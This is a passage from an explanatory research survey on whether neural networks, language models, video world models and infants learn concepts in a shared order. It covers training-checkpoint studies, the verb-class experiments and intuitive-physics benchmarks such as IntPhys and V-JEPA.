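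The theory predicted poorly what these networks would learn when its predictions were based on the network at the start of training, which matters for the second premise. When Simon and colleagues used measurements from the trained network instead, the theory accounted for slightly more than half of what the network had learned. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that learning happens in stages than that those stages can be predicted. Simon and colleagues also tracked the size of each direction, but didn't test whether it represented a concept such as "dog" or "wheel".

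### When the learner predicts its own representation

The ones on the diagonal of I rule out a useless solution in which every photo gets the same representation. Other methods have no such safeguard in their loss. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that represent the current situation x as Φ(x) and learn to predict the representation of the next one:

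L = ‖P(Φ(xₜ)) − Φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

If Φ gives the same numbers for every situation, the predictor P can predict them perfectly and the loss is zero. In the sofa example, such a network would make no errors, but its numbers would contain no information about the ball. Researchers call this representational collapse. It doesn't bring the loss to zero when a model predicts pixels or words, because the data fix the target.

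In practice, many such agents learn useful representations anyway. Tang and colleagues traced this to two details of training. The predictor adapts faster than the representation, so it stays close to the best predictor for the current representation. Training also treats the target, Φ(xₜ₊₁), as a constant when calculating the gradient, so it can't reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction. They proved that, under idealized conditions, the features in Φ then keep their lengths and the angles between them, so features that start out different can't become the same. They checked this in 100 small random environments, using representations with two features. When they removed either detail, the features began to merge.

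Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee that the features are useful. If moving from one situation to another is always as likely as moving back, training pushes the features towards the patterns that carry the most information about what happens next. But many everyday events aren't reversible; a broken cup, for example, doesn't reassemble itself. Tang and colleagues found that in such cases training can make the features less informative for a while, and that in some environments they hardly improve at all. They proposed adding a second representation and also predicting backwards in time. For these learners, the first premise therefore depends on the training method as well as the world, and the theorems about the method don't establish an order of learning.

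### Where the proofs stop

According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers had proved stepwise learning for linear networks and for some two-layer nonlinear networks with particular data, but not for the full training of deeper nonlinear networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* covers deep nonlinear networks, but proves only the first step away from small weights. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extended the theory to other designs, including the attention mechanism used in transformers. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), the exact stages apply best to early learning and simple settings, and in larger networks they mix with noisier effects.

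Sudden progress isn't good evidence of these stages either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that gradual improvements in many components can together produce a sharp jump in the whole network's performance.

The order also depends on the training algorithm. Muon, an alternative to ordinary gradient descent, makes the modes of each update about equally large, so strong modes no longer dominate. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) reports that Muon learned strong and weak modes at more balanced rates on image datasets where some classes were much rarer than others. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes similar gains for rare classes in text. Two learners with the same data could therefore learn concepts on different schedules. Nobody has shown which kind of algorithm the brain's learning resembles in this respect.

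### Four causes of early learning

A concept may come early because the learner meets it often. Zhao and Thrampoulidis isolated this cause by training a model on four classes, two that were common and two that each appeared in only one context. The model separated the common classes by step 13, began to recognize the rare ones around step 30, and stopped confusing the rare ones with each other later. If frequency were the only cause, the order would depend heavily on the learner's surroundings, and a child who grew up with goats would learn "goat" before "car".

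Variance explained differs from frequency, though people easily confuse the two. Suppose nine properties belong to the canary and the salmon alone, and one property belongs to the oak and the rose alone. Every property is equally common. But the nine occur together, so they form one mode of strength √18, while the single property has a strength of √2, and the network learns the nine about three times as fast. Of the causes of early learning, this one gives the best reason to expect objects to be learned early, because a cup's colour, shape and weight all move together when someone picks it up, in any house.

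A network that favours simple solutions may be slow to learn a complex concept, even one that is common and informative. Imagine berries that are edible if they are either red or round, but not both. When the four combinations are equally common, knowing only a berry's colour or only its shape doesn't help you predict whether it is edible. A linear network can never learn this rule, and a nonlinear one has to learn how colour and shape combine. Zhang and colleagues call a solution simple if it needs few hidden units. *Position* (2026) describes another form of the preference for simplicity, in which networks first learn differences between class averages, then correlations between pairs of variables, and later more complex patterns. It also raises the possibility that networks actually favour frequent patterns, which happen to be simple in the data that people collect.

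Some of the preference for simplicity comes from the network's design. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) cites work that sampled parameters at random. Among the sampled functions that fitted the training data perfectly, the most common also tended to be the ones that gradient descent found. A brain and a transformer could have different simplicity preferences.

Finally, one concept can depend on another. A model can't represent "the ball is behind the sofa" in any general way until it can represent the ball and the sofa. Saxe's equations leave out this dependence, because each mode grows at its own rate whether or not the network has learned the others. Saxe and colleagues say that some abilities need a more complex network, including working out causes and assigning items to roles in a situation. Dependence would be the most reliable source of a shared order,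 since a learner with different data or a different training algorithm would still need to represent the ball before it could represent the ball as hidden. But dependence orders only some concepts, and doesn't determine whether a child learns "ball" or "sofa" first.

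## The order in which language models learn

Developers of some open language models publish checkpoints, which are copies saved during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same tests to see when a model first passes each test and whether other models pass them in the same order, as the second premise predicts.

### The implicit curriculum

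In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed the implicit curriculum hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, language models learn skills in a stable order, different models share this order, and a skill made up of simpler ones comes no earlier than its parts. The curriculum is implicit because nobody sorts the training text from easy to hard.

Liu and colleagues put together 91 short tasks. Fifty-three are simple, such as copying a string of letters, changing "run" to "running", or naming the capital of Afghanistan. The other 38 combine simple steps, such as changing "run" to "RUNNING". The researchers tested models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. For each model, they used about 20 checkpoints from up to the first trillion tokens of training (a token is a word or part of a word).

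The emergence time of a task τ in a model m is the first checkpoint t at which accuracy exceeds a threshold θ:

t*(τ, m) = min { t : accuracy(τ, m, t) > θ }

In the main comparison, θ was 80 per cent. Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by emergence time in each model, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. If there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's two ranks. For example, two models that learn four tasks in the same order except for one swap of neighbours have a ρ of 0.8.

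Across 45 pairs of models, ρ averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The lowest value was between the smallest Pythia model and the largest OLMo-2 model, which differ in size, age and training data. Two models from the same family, Amber and Crystal, had a ρ of 0.87, although Amber's training data was mostly ordinary language and Crystal's was oriented towards code. Every model learned early to copy and to work out whom a simple pronoun refers to. Capitalizing letters came next, then word forms such as plurals, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Multi-step arithmetic and many of the composite tasks came late.

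This agreement depends on using a fixed threshold. When Liu and colleagues recorded when a model reached half of its own best score on each task, the average ρ fell to 0.53, and for one pair it was below 0.1. They suggest that this measure misleads for weak models, because a model that never scores above 10 per cent on a task would count as having learned it at 5 per cent. The fixed threshold suits the second premise better, since a reward can only attach to a concept that the learner has in some usable form. But it also lets the difficulty of a task affect the ranking. Liu and colleagues ranked all the tasks that a model never learned as tied for last, so some of the agreement comes from tasks that were too hard for every model. For instance, scores on most tasks that involved spelling a word backwards stayed near zero throughout.

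The results for composite tasks were more mixed. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it emerged before one part, and in 3 it emerged before both. Those 3 all involved giving a first letter. The simple version of that task may have been harder because it includes whole phrases, while the composites use single words.

The threshold also tends to make models pass composite tasks later than simple ones. If a model gets each of two steps right 85 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both right only 72 per cent of the time. It would pass both simple tasks and fail the composite, even if combining them required no more learning. The exceptions may be more informative, because they suggest that models don't always build a skill from the parts that people would use. Liu and colleagues cite work by Khandelwal and Pavlick, who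 found that language models solve some composite tasks step by step and others directly.

### Predicting a learning curve from representations

Liu and colleagues also asked whether tasks that a model represents similarly have similar learning curves. They summarized each task as a function vector, v, by averaging the model's activity just before it answers, over prompts that it answers correctly. The similarity of two tasks is then

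K(vᵢ, vⱼ) = exp(−‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. To predict the curve of a composite task, they left that task out and combined the curves of the others, with weights based on these similarities.

Across 26 composite tasks, the average R² between the predicted and actual curves ranged from 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. (An R² of 1 means that the curves rise and fall together perfectly.) In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the R² was 0.99 for translating French into English in capital letters, but only 0.51 for translating English into French in capital letters.

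R² measures how well a predicted curve matches the shape of the real one, so it can be high even when the predicted curve's height is wrong. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks to make the predictions, R² for the largest OLMo-2 model rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error in accuracy grew from 10 to 24 percentage points. Across all the models, the error grew by about 14 points. Composite tasks therefore share something that their parts don't capture.

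The method reconstructs learning curves but doesn't forecast them, because extracting function vectors requires a model that can already do the task, and the prediction for each checkpoint uses the other tasks' accuracy at that same checkpoint. Still, the result links the order of learning to the model's internal organization, which a ranking of test scores can't do.

### Classes before members

Linguists disagree about whether children learn classes of words before they learn how individual words behave. On the abstraction-first view, a child learns early that verbs like "give" and "sell" take a recipient, and applies this to new verbs. On the exemplar-first view, she stores the uses she hears of each verb and generalizes later. The theory of Saxe and colleagues, in which broad distinctions are learned first, would support the abstraction-first view.

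In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) looked for the same difference in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using 450 checkpoints from 400,000 training steps. They chose four classes of verb. Verbs like "give" and verbs of motion like "go" can both be followed by "to the", but the next noun is a recipient for "give" and a place for "go". Verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray" can both be followed by "with the", but the next noun is a partner for "speak" and a substance for "spray". For each verb, they collected real sentences, cut them off just before the noun, and averaged the model's probability for each possible next word across those sentences.

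They compared the resulting distributions, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

H is again uncertainty, here in natural units, so D runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no words in common. If D increases between verbs in the same class, the model has learned something about individual verbs. It has learned something about the class if D is reliably larger between a verb and those in the other class than between that verb and others in its own.

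For the "give" and "go" classes, the difference between classes appeared 50 steps before verbs within a class began to diverge. For the "speak" and "spray" classes, both changes began at the same time. Differences between individual verbs never came first. The model's predictions for a typical noun also changed together for verbs in the same class. For example, the probability of "airport" followed a similar path for different motion verbs early in training and diverged only later.

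To check whether any learner would show this pattern on the same text, Jian and Manning built a baseline that only counts which words occur with each verb. In the baseline, individual verbs first became more distinct from each other, then grouped into classes as the counts grew. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction that the baseline lacks.

They found similar results for two points of grammar, whether a verb needs an object and how relative clauses work. Across three training runs, before step 100, the model began to distinguish verbs that need an object. It began to distinguish the four verb classes after step 100 and relative clauses after step 1,000. But it learned relative clauses at different times for different verbs, typically starting at step 950 for verbs like "speak" and step 1,900 for verbs like "give". So even the more abstract knowledge was tied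 to particular verb classes at first. Jian and Manning acknowledge that the order might reflect how common each construction is.

### The same pattern from a memorizer

In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) replied that learners with no abstractions can produce the same order. Their simulated learners estimate each verb's distribution only from examples of that verb, so nothing they learn about "give" affects their estimate for "sell".

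One of these learners starts with a count of k for every word in its vocabulary, then adds the words it observes. With a vocabulary of V words, its estimate after n observations is

P(word | verb) = (count + k) / (n + kV)

A small k makes the learner sensitive to single observations. Suppose V is 1,000 and the learner has seen "give" once, with "family", and "sell" once, with "public". If k is 0.001, the learner gives "family" a probability of about 50 per cent after "give", and the divergence between the two verbs is about 0.34. If k is 1, the learner gives "family" only 0.2 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for any other word, and the divergence is about 0.0002.

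Houghton and Kapatsinski then applied two rules intended to match Jian and Manning's criteria. Class learning begins when at least 10 per cent of verbs pass the test for being closer to their own class. Individual learning begins when the average divergence within a class stays above 0.01. The order depended on k:

| k | Class first | Individual verbs first | Same time | One or both not detected |
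|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 17% | 2% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 10% | 3% |

In a second simulation, they removed the randomness of individual observations. Each verb's estimate moved smoothly from the uniform distribution U, in which every word is equally likely, to the verb's true distribution P:

P̂ = (1 − α)U + αP

As α rose from 0 to 1, class learning came first in 85 per cent of 5,400 runs. Most exceptions occurred where the classes differed only slightly or individual verbs varied a lot.

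The two rules explain why. The class rule is relative, because it asks only whether some distances are larger than others, however small they are. The rule for individual verbs requires a fixed amount of divergence. While α is small, the divergence between two verbs is approximately

D ≈ α² · (V/8) · Σ(P₁ − P₂)²

so all distances grow at the same rate and keep the same ranking. Suppose that the distance is 2α² between classes and α² within a class. At α = 0.01, these distances are only 0.0002 and 0.0001, but the class rule can already detect the difference. The other rule has to wait until α passes 0.1. The classes seem to come first, although the learner has been learning both kinds of difference from the start.

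The order of onsets therefore can't show by itself whether a model learns abstractions first. Jian and Manning's counting baseline can't show this either, because it represents only one kind of memorizer. Houghton and Kapatsinski cite evidence that transformers weigh individual observations against class averages, which would reduce early noise much as a large k does. They don't claim that GPT-2 is a memorizer, and they allow that it may learn abstractions first. Their word distributions are artificial, so the value of k at which the order changes doesn't apply to real text.

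They also question whether the two kinds of knowledge can be separated in a neural network. "Give" behaves partly like "sell", so learning how "give" behaves already includes learning about its class.

For the account of value learning, it matters whether the verbs share an internal variable. If they do, a single update to it changes the model's behaviour for the whole class. In a pure memorizer, updating one verb's entry leaves another verb's entry unchanged, even if the two are nearly identical. An experiment could test for a shared variable by training a checkpoint on new facts about "give" and measuring whether its predictions for "sell" change too. The result would be more direct evidence than the timing of two thresholds.

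### From plants and animals to pines and oaks

Jones and McClelland (2025), in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, tested Saxe's predictions about meaning in a one-layer transformer small enough to analyse in detail. They trained it on 92 three-word sentences, such as "robin can fly", about eight plants and animals.

The model first learned which endings go with the middle word, whatever the subject. After "robin can", for example, it predicted abilities, including some that robins don't have. It then learned to tell plants from animals, then trees from flowers, and finally one tree from another. The pine was the only plant in the data without leaves, but for a while the model became more confident that a pine has leaves. That confidence fell as it learned to tell pines from oaks. Saxe's linear network makes the same kind of temporary error.

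The patterns that accounted for more of the data appeared earlier and grew more steeply, as Saxe's equation predicts, although a transformer violates several of the equation's assumptions. Jones and McClelland found that the network's design also affects timing. Information about the middle word can reach the output through two sets of weights, while information about the subject has to pass through four, and the longer route is slower to learn.

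This is good evidence that transformers can learn in the same coarse-to-fine order as linear networks, but weaker evidence about models trained on ordinary text. Jones and McClelland compared how their model and ten pretrained language models represent the eight subjects, and found an average correlation of 0.73 between the patterns of similarity. But they examined the language models only after training, and those models could have learned similar representations in a different order.

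### When a model can express what it represents

Most of the dates above come from what models predict, and a model might represent something before it can use it in a prediction. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied this delay. The last step of a language model compares its final internal activity, h, with a list of output weights, w, for each token v. The token's score is

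score(v) = h · w_v

The model learns both h and the output weights during training, so a wrong answer may mean that h lacks the necessary information or that the output weights don't yet use it.

He and colleagues tested sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are" and not "is". In Pythia 6.9B, a probe could predict from h whether the subject was singular or plural with nearly perfect accuracy by step 512, when the model still chose between the two verb forms no better than chance. A probe given only the words of the prompt also stayed near chance, so the model had computed something that the probe couldn't get from the individual words.

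They also swapped output weights between checkpoints. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, Pythia 1B at step 256 predicted better with the output weights from step 1,000 than with its own. Swaps with the finished model's weights are harder to interpret. At step 1,000, these swaps raised accuracy at choosing verb forms from 80 to 92.5 per cent, but accuracy fell to 57 per cent when He and colleagues rotated the final weights to line up with the earlier ones.

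He and colleagues found that the output weights of three Pythia models reorganized most between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training. Around the same time, the weights came to reflect the meanings of words. The researchers trained probes to recognize 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, from the output weights of Pythia 160M. Accuracy for the typical category rose from 50 per cent, or chance, to 87 per cent by the end of training. By step 1,000, accuracy for every category was higher than token frequency, length and similar properties could explain in matched comparisons. He and colleagues say this fits Papadimitriou and Prince's finding that vocabulary embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual tokens, become organized early. Because the 35 categories are all broad, the result doesn't show whether models learn broad categories before narrow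 ones.

In OLMo-2 7B, the largest reorganization came between 1 and 3 per cent of the way through training, but it was not clearly distinguishable from chance. The timing also depends on the training settings. He et al. trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the learning rate of the output weights. Each fourfold increase in that rate halved the step at which the typical component of the weights peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. The delay between representing information and expressing it also ended sooner, while the final losses were nearly equal. They ran each setting only once.

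This delay probably has little effect on the order Liu and colleagues found, because Pythia's reorganization ends after about 3 billion tokens and they sampled their models roughly every 20 billion tokens. It is more likely to affect Jian and Manning's dates, several of which fall within the first few hundred steps. The study by He and colleagues didn't include GPT-2, but if GPT-2's output weights also lag, some of those dates could reflect when the model learned to express a distinction it already represented.

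None of these studies shows when models learn sentiment, harm or truth, concepts that would matter for a model whose developers reward it for being helpful or honest. Liu's closest tasks test whether a model can tell if a conclusion follows from stated facts, which it could do without any general concept of truth. To find when such a concept appears, researchers could train a probe at every checkpoint, as He and colleagues did for singular and plural subjects. They would also need to run the probe on the untrained network, to see how much it can pick up before the network has learned anything.

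## Objects in video models and in infants

Turner and Pope's main example of an early concept is the object. Video models and infants are good cases for testing this example, because researchers can study the models' predictions and the infants' expectations about objects without using words.

### What counts as an object

Developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke use "object" to mean a bounded, cohesive body that moves on a continuous path and doesn't pass through other bodies. A cup is cohesive because lifting it by the handle brings the rest along, unlike a pile of sand, where lifting a handful leaves the rest behind. The cup also can't get from the table to the sink without crossing the space between them (continuity), or pass through the side of the sink (solidity). Object permanence is the further expectation that the cup still exists when nobody can see it.

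An object differs from a region of an image. A cat behind a fence appears as several strips but is one object, while a shadow can be a single region but isn't an object. An object also differs from a category. You can follow a gadget across a room without knowing what kind of thing it is, and recognizing something as a cup on two occasions doesn't tell you whether it was the same cup.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, used cohesion to find objects. They trained a model on pairs of video frames less than half a second apart. The model received all of the first frame and a tenth of the second frame, and had to predict the rest. To find an object, they moved one small patch of it and checked which other pixels the model predicted would move too. The model was trained without object labels, but it outlined objects about as well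 as some systems trained on labelled images.

### A ball behind a screen

Suppose a plain ball, 40 pixels wide, rolls across a video. It covers about 1,260 pixels, so 16 frames contain about 60,000 colour values for the ball alone. Just eight numbers account for nearly all of them: two for position, two for velocity, one for size and three for colour. If the ball starts at x₀ and has a steady velocity v, its position after t frames is

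x(t) = x₀ + vt

Now suppose it moves 5 pixels per frame and reaches a screen 100 pixels wide at frame 20. It is completely hidden from frame 28 until its front edge comes out at frame 40. The same eight numbers predict when and where it will come out, and what colour it will be.

These numbers also roughly meet the two conditions for a natural latent. You can work them out from either the frames before the ball disappears or the frames after it returns. Once you know them, the earlier frames barely help you predict the later ones, as long as nothing disturbs the ball behind the screen. This is a reason to expect different learners to form the same summary.

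Describing the motion in real video also takes little information. When Aw and colleagues showed their model 10 per cent of the second frame, the error in the parts that stayed hidden fell by about 90 per cent. The first frame already shows what things look like, so the extra patches mainly have to convey how the objects and the camera moved.

### How to measure surprise

A baby can't tell psychologists what she expects, so they often use the violation-of-expectation method. They show her two matched events, one of which is physically impossible, and time how long she looks at each. If she looks longer at the impossible event, they infer that she expected something else. They often begin by repeating a similar event until she loses interest. This step, called habituation, is meant to reduce the effect of simple preferences.

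For a model, prediction error takes the place of looking time. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, calculated the "surprise" at time t as

Sₜ = ‖p(f(past)) − g(future)‖₁

Here f turns the frames so far into a representation, p predicts the representation of the next frames, and g computes their actual representation. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual representations. The researchers average Sₜ over each video and count a pair as correct if the impossible video has the higher average. Random guessing would get 50 per cent of pairs correct.

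Careful tests use sets of four videos. In a test of object permanence, a ball might be present throughout, be absent throughout, vanish behind a screen, or appear from behind the screen without having gone there. Each ending, with or without the ball, occurs in one possible video and one impossible one, so a preference for scenes with balls doesn't help distinguish the possible from the impossible.

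### What infants expect

In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman reported that five-month-olds expect a hidden object to go on existing. The infants watched a screen swing up and back like a drawbridge, hiding a box behind it as it rose. The screen either stopped where the box stood or carried on through that space, and the infants looked longer at the second, impossible event. Baillargeon later found the same reaction at 3.5 months, according to *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*. That paper also cites experiments in which eight-month-olds looked longer when someone retrieved an object from the wrong one of two hiding places.

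The drawbridge experiment tests two expectations together, that the box persists and that the screen won't pass through it. An infant who has only the first expectation has no reason to look longer.

Infants seem to understand less when they have to search for an object. Nine-month-olds who have found a toy at place A often reach for A again after watching someone hide it at place B. The psychologist Jean Piaget, who described this error, thought their grasp of object permanence was still fragile. According to *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), he believed infants develop it gradually by acting on things.

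Other critics doubt that looking times reveal expectations at all. In the drawbridge experiment, for example, the screen moves further in the impossible event, and infants might just prefer to watch that movement. *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation of expectation* (Dunn and Bremner, 2016) compared six-month-olds' reactions to a new object with their reactions when someone had secretly switched the object. Looking time increased in both cases, so it couldn't separate a broken expectation from novelty. But the infants looked towards other people more after the secret switch, a behaviour called "social looking", so they did distinguish the two cases.

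Another study avoided the drawbridge and measured infants' pupils, which can widen in response to unexpected events. An occluder opened to reveal either an object or an empty place. Each outcome was expected on some trials and unexpected on others, so the researchers could compare reactions to identical pictures. The study's result is in its title, *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects*. Unlike an earlier pupil study, this one had no familiarization phase, and that may have made the task harder. Depending on the method, the first evidence of object permanence appears between 3.5 and 18 months of age.

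### Inborn or learned

Spelke, Baillargeon and others have proposed that humans have core knowledge, a set of inborn or early-developing systems for representing objects, space, number and other basic features of the world. Their disagreement with Piaget matters for the argument about values. If the genome supplies the object concept, infants could have it early without learning it by prediction, and a video model might learn it late or not at all. Children could still come to value objects early, but the second premise would no longer extend from them to machines. Turner and Pope assume that the cortex learns its concepts, which puts them closer to Piaget, although Piaget gave action a larger role than prediction.

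Aw and colleagues point out that "innate" can describe either the content of a mind or the machinery that learns it. They propose that infants inherit an architecture, a learning method and simple procedures for extracting things like depth and objects from a predictor, and learn everything else. Researchers can use a video model to test whether this kind of learning is sufficient, but not to show that infants learn this way.

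### From PLATO to V-JEPA

PLATO, a DeepMind system, was an early test of this kind. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) reports that PLATO learned from video to predict how objects move, and that it showed more surprise at impossible events than comparison models that didn't treat objects as separate units. The tests of persistence used sets of two possible and two impossible videos, each 15 frames long. Susan Hespos, an infant researcher who wasn't involved in the work, told Scientific American that learning from experience can achieve a lot but has limits.

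PLATO received masks that outlined the objects, so its results can show that a model can learn rules about objects that are already separated for it, but not that it learns to separate them by predicting.

V-JEPA, a model from Meta, learns only from video. During training, parts of a clip are hidden, and the predictor learns to predict representations of those parts rather than their pixels. The target representations come from a second encoder whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's, which helps prevent the collapse that Tang and colleagues studied.

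Garrido and colleagues trained V-JEPA on about two million ordinary videos and tested it on three benchmarks without further training. It scored 98 per cent on IntPhys (simple simulated scenes), 66 per cent on GRASP (also simulated) and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab (real footage). Untrained networks scored close to chance. On a larger IntPhys test set, V-JEPA was wrong on fewer than 0.3 per cent of pairs for each property, while people were wrong on 12.5 to 30 per cent.

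The table shows which properties accounted for the success of a smaller version of V-JEPA trained only on tutorial videos. It gives the average accuracy of five trained models and of twenty untrained ones on the properties where training made a statistically significant difference.

| Property | Benchmark | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
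| Object permanence | InfLevel-lab | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Continuity | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Continuity | GRASP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Constant shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

On GRASP, training didn't significantly improve accuracy for solidity, collisions or constant colour. It also made no significant difference for gravity or solidity on InfLevel-lab. Those videos require the model to remember an earlier scene showing, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, so the model may have failed because it didn't remember that scene.

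V-JEPA still scored over 70 per cent on every IntPhys property when it was trained on only 128 hours of tutorial videos. A baby awake for ten hours a day sees that much in about two weeks. But the training went through the videos about 2,000 times, and adults had made them to show clearly what they were doing. Accuracy also depended on the type of video, and stayed near chance after training on short clips of particular motions, such as throwing something.

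Garrido and colleagues conclude that a learner doesn't need hard-wired core knowledge to understand intuitive physics. Their results are good evidence that a general learning method can produce some of the right expectations about objects. It is less clear how well those scores measure whether a model has a concept of an object.

### Harder videos

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, built a more demanding benchmark with realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of view. They tested several kinds of model on both benchmarks:

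| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Representations | 98.3% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Representations | 87.2% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | Compressed video | 85.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Text | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| People | | | 92.4% |

The Gemini models are multimodal language models, which take video as input but answer in text. They had to judge whether a video was plausible, so their scores depend partly on the wording of the question. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may score differently.

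The results for models that predict pixels or text don't rule out learning about objects through either kind of training. Cosmos, which learns to predict a compressed form of video designed for generating images, did well on IntPhys. Bordes and colleagues think memory is an important reason for the lower scores on IntPhys 2, since the models work with short clips but have to keep track of hidden objects for longer.

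### What a predictor keeps of a hidden ball

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested memory more directly. They made pairs of simulated videos in which a ball either kept rolling or vanished, and hid the part of the picture where the two differed. V-JEPA 2 had to predict the hidden part. They compared its prediction, ẑ, with its encoder's representations of the two versions:

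e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

If e is positive, the prediction is closer to the version with the ball. For one of the three model sizes, e was positive in 92 per cent of scenes just after the ball disappeared, but in none about a quarter of a second later. The other two sizes' predictions were also soon closer to the version without the ball. When the ball had stopped before it was hidden, the predictions were closer to the version with the ball in only 13 to 41 per cent of scenes on average, depending on model size. Copying the last view would have been closer to that version in 97 to 98 per cent.

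A weak trace of the ball remained in the model's prediction. When Xie and Alanwar hid 90 per cent of the remaining picture, as in the model's original training, one model size tracked a moving ball for 1.1 seconds. The encoder retained much more information about the ball. After a box had closed over a ball, a probe could still detect from the encoder's activity that the ball was inside for the remaining 3.5 seconds of the clip. But when Xie and Alanwar applied the same probe to the predictor's output, it found the ball in only 2 per cent of scenes after half a second.

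V-JEPA's training may explain this. It hides the same part of the picture for the whole clip, so the predictor can often fill the gap from the visible surroundings in the same frame, without using earlier frames. After 16,000 more training steps with the same kind of hidden region, on other collections of natural video, a model that had previously lost track of a moving ball almost immediately could track it for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. When the training instead hid a region from some point until the end of the clip, the model tended to predict that a moving ball would stay where it was last visible. Predictive training can therefore produce object permanence, but it doesn't do so automatically.

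Xie and Alanwar's experiments also suggest that at least part of an IntPhys score reflects something other than an understanding of objects. They trained V-JEPA 2 for 3,000 steps on simulated balls in boxes, which taught it to expect the ball when the box opened and raised its IntPhys score from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent. But training on another set of videos, in which every object jumped to a random position in each frame, also raised the score, to 88.7 per cent, even though those videos constantly break the rule of continuity. The experiments used V-JEPA 2, so they don't show how the original V-JEPA scored 98 per cent.

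The baby who turns around for her juice has to represent a pouch she can't see, in the part of her mind that guides her actions. If a robot planned with a predictor like the released V-JEPA 2, a reward could strengthen its responses to a visible pouch more easily than its responses to a hidden one, even though its encoder held information about both. This is an inference from the experiments, since nobody gave these models rewards.

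Cosmos had a different weakness. It predicted that a ball that had been in a stationary box for about one or two seconds would still be there when the box opened, but it no longer predicted this when the box moved with the ball inside. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports success on an easier test, in which a smaller predictive model's surprise was higher when a visible object suddenly jumped to another place. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* provides training data and tests for permanence and solidity in three-dimensional scenes, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used two-dimensional ones.

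### Learning from a child's point of view

Most of these models learned from videos that no infant would see. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of footage from cameras worn by three young children. The model scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2, the same as guessing. But in the same comparison V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored only 52 per cent, so the benchmark was too hard to show much about how useful the children's footage is for training.

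Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, used easier tests. They trained V-JEPA on BabyView, another collection of videos from children's head cameras, with about 868 hours of footage. The model's accuracy stayed near 50 per cent on PLATO's test videos and reached only the mid-50s on IntPhys. This still isn't a fair comparison of the two kinds of experience, because their encoder was about a seventh the size of the best V-JEPA model's and processed about a hundredth as many clips.

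Xu and Cai also checked whether the prediction error increased where the impossible event happened. For an early version of their model, the error across the whole picture and the error at that place gave different answers for 43 of 150 pairs. In some pairs, the possible event had the higher error, perhaps because it contained a moving object and the impossible event didn't. Psychologists face the same difficulty with looking times, because a baby may look at a scene for reasons unrelated to the impossible event.

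Aw and colleagues got much better results from BabyView with their own training method. Their model scored close to 100 per cent in most categories of a test in which a hand moves one or two objects, while a version of V-JEPA 2 trained on the same footage did not. The test didn't cover object permanence, and it was fairly easy, since it revealed where the hand would go and counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the true outcome than the starting picture was. Still, the comparison suggests that what a model learns about objects from a child's experience depends heavily on how it is trained.

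### Whether the order matches

The second premise requires a shared order, and the evidence for one is thin. Aw and colleagues measured how much of the training their model needed to make 80 per cent of its eventual improvement on each task:

| Ability | Share of training |
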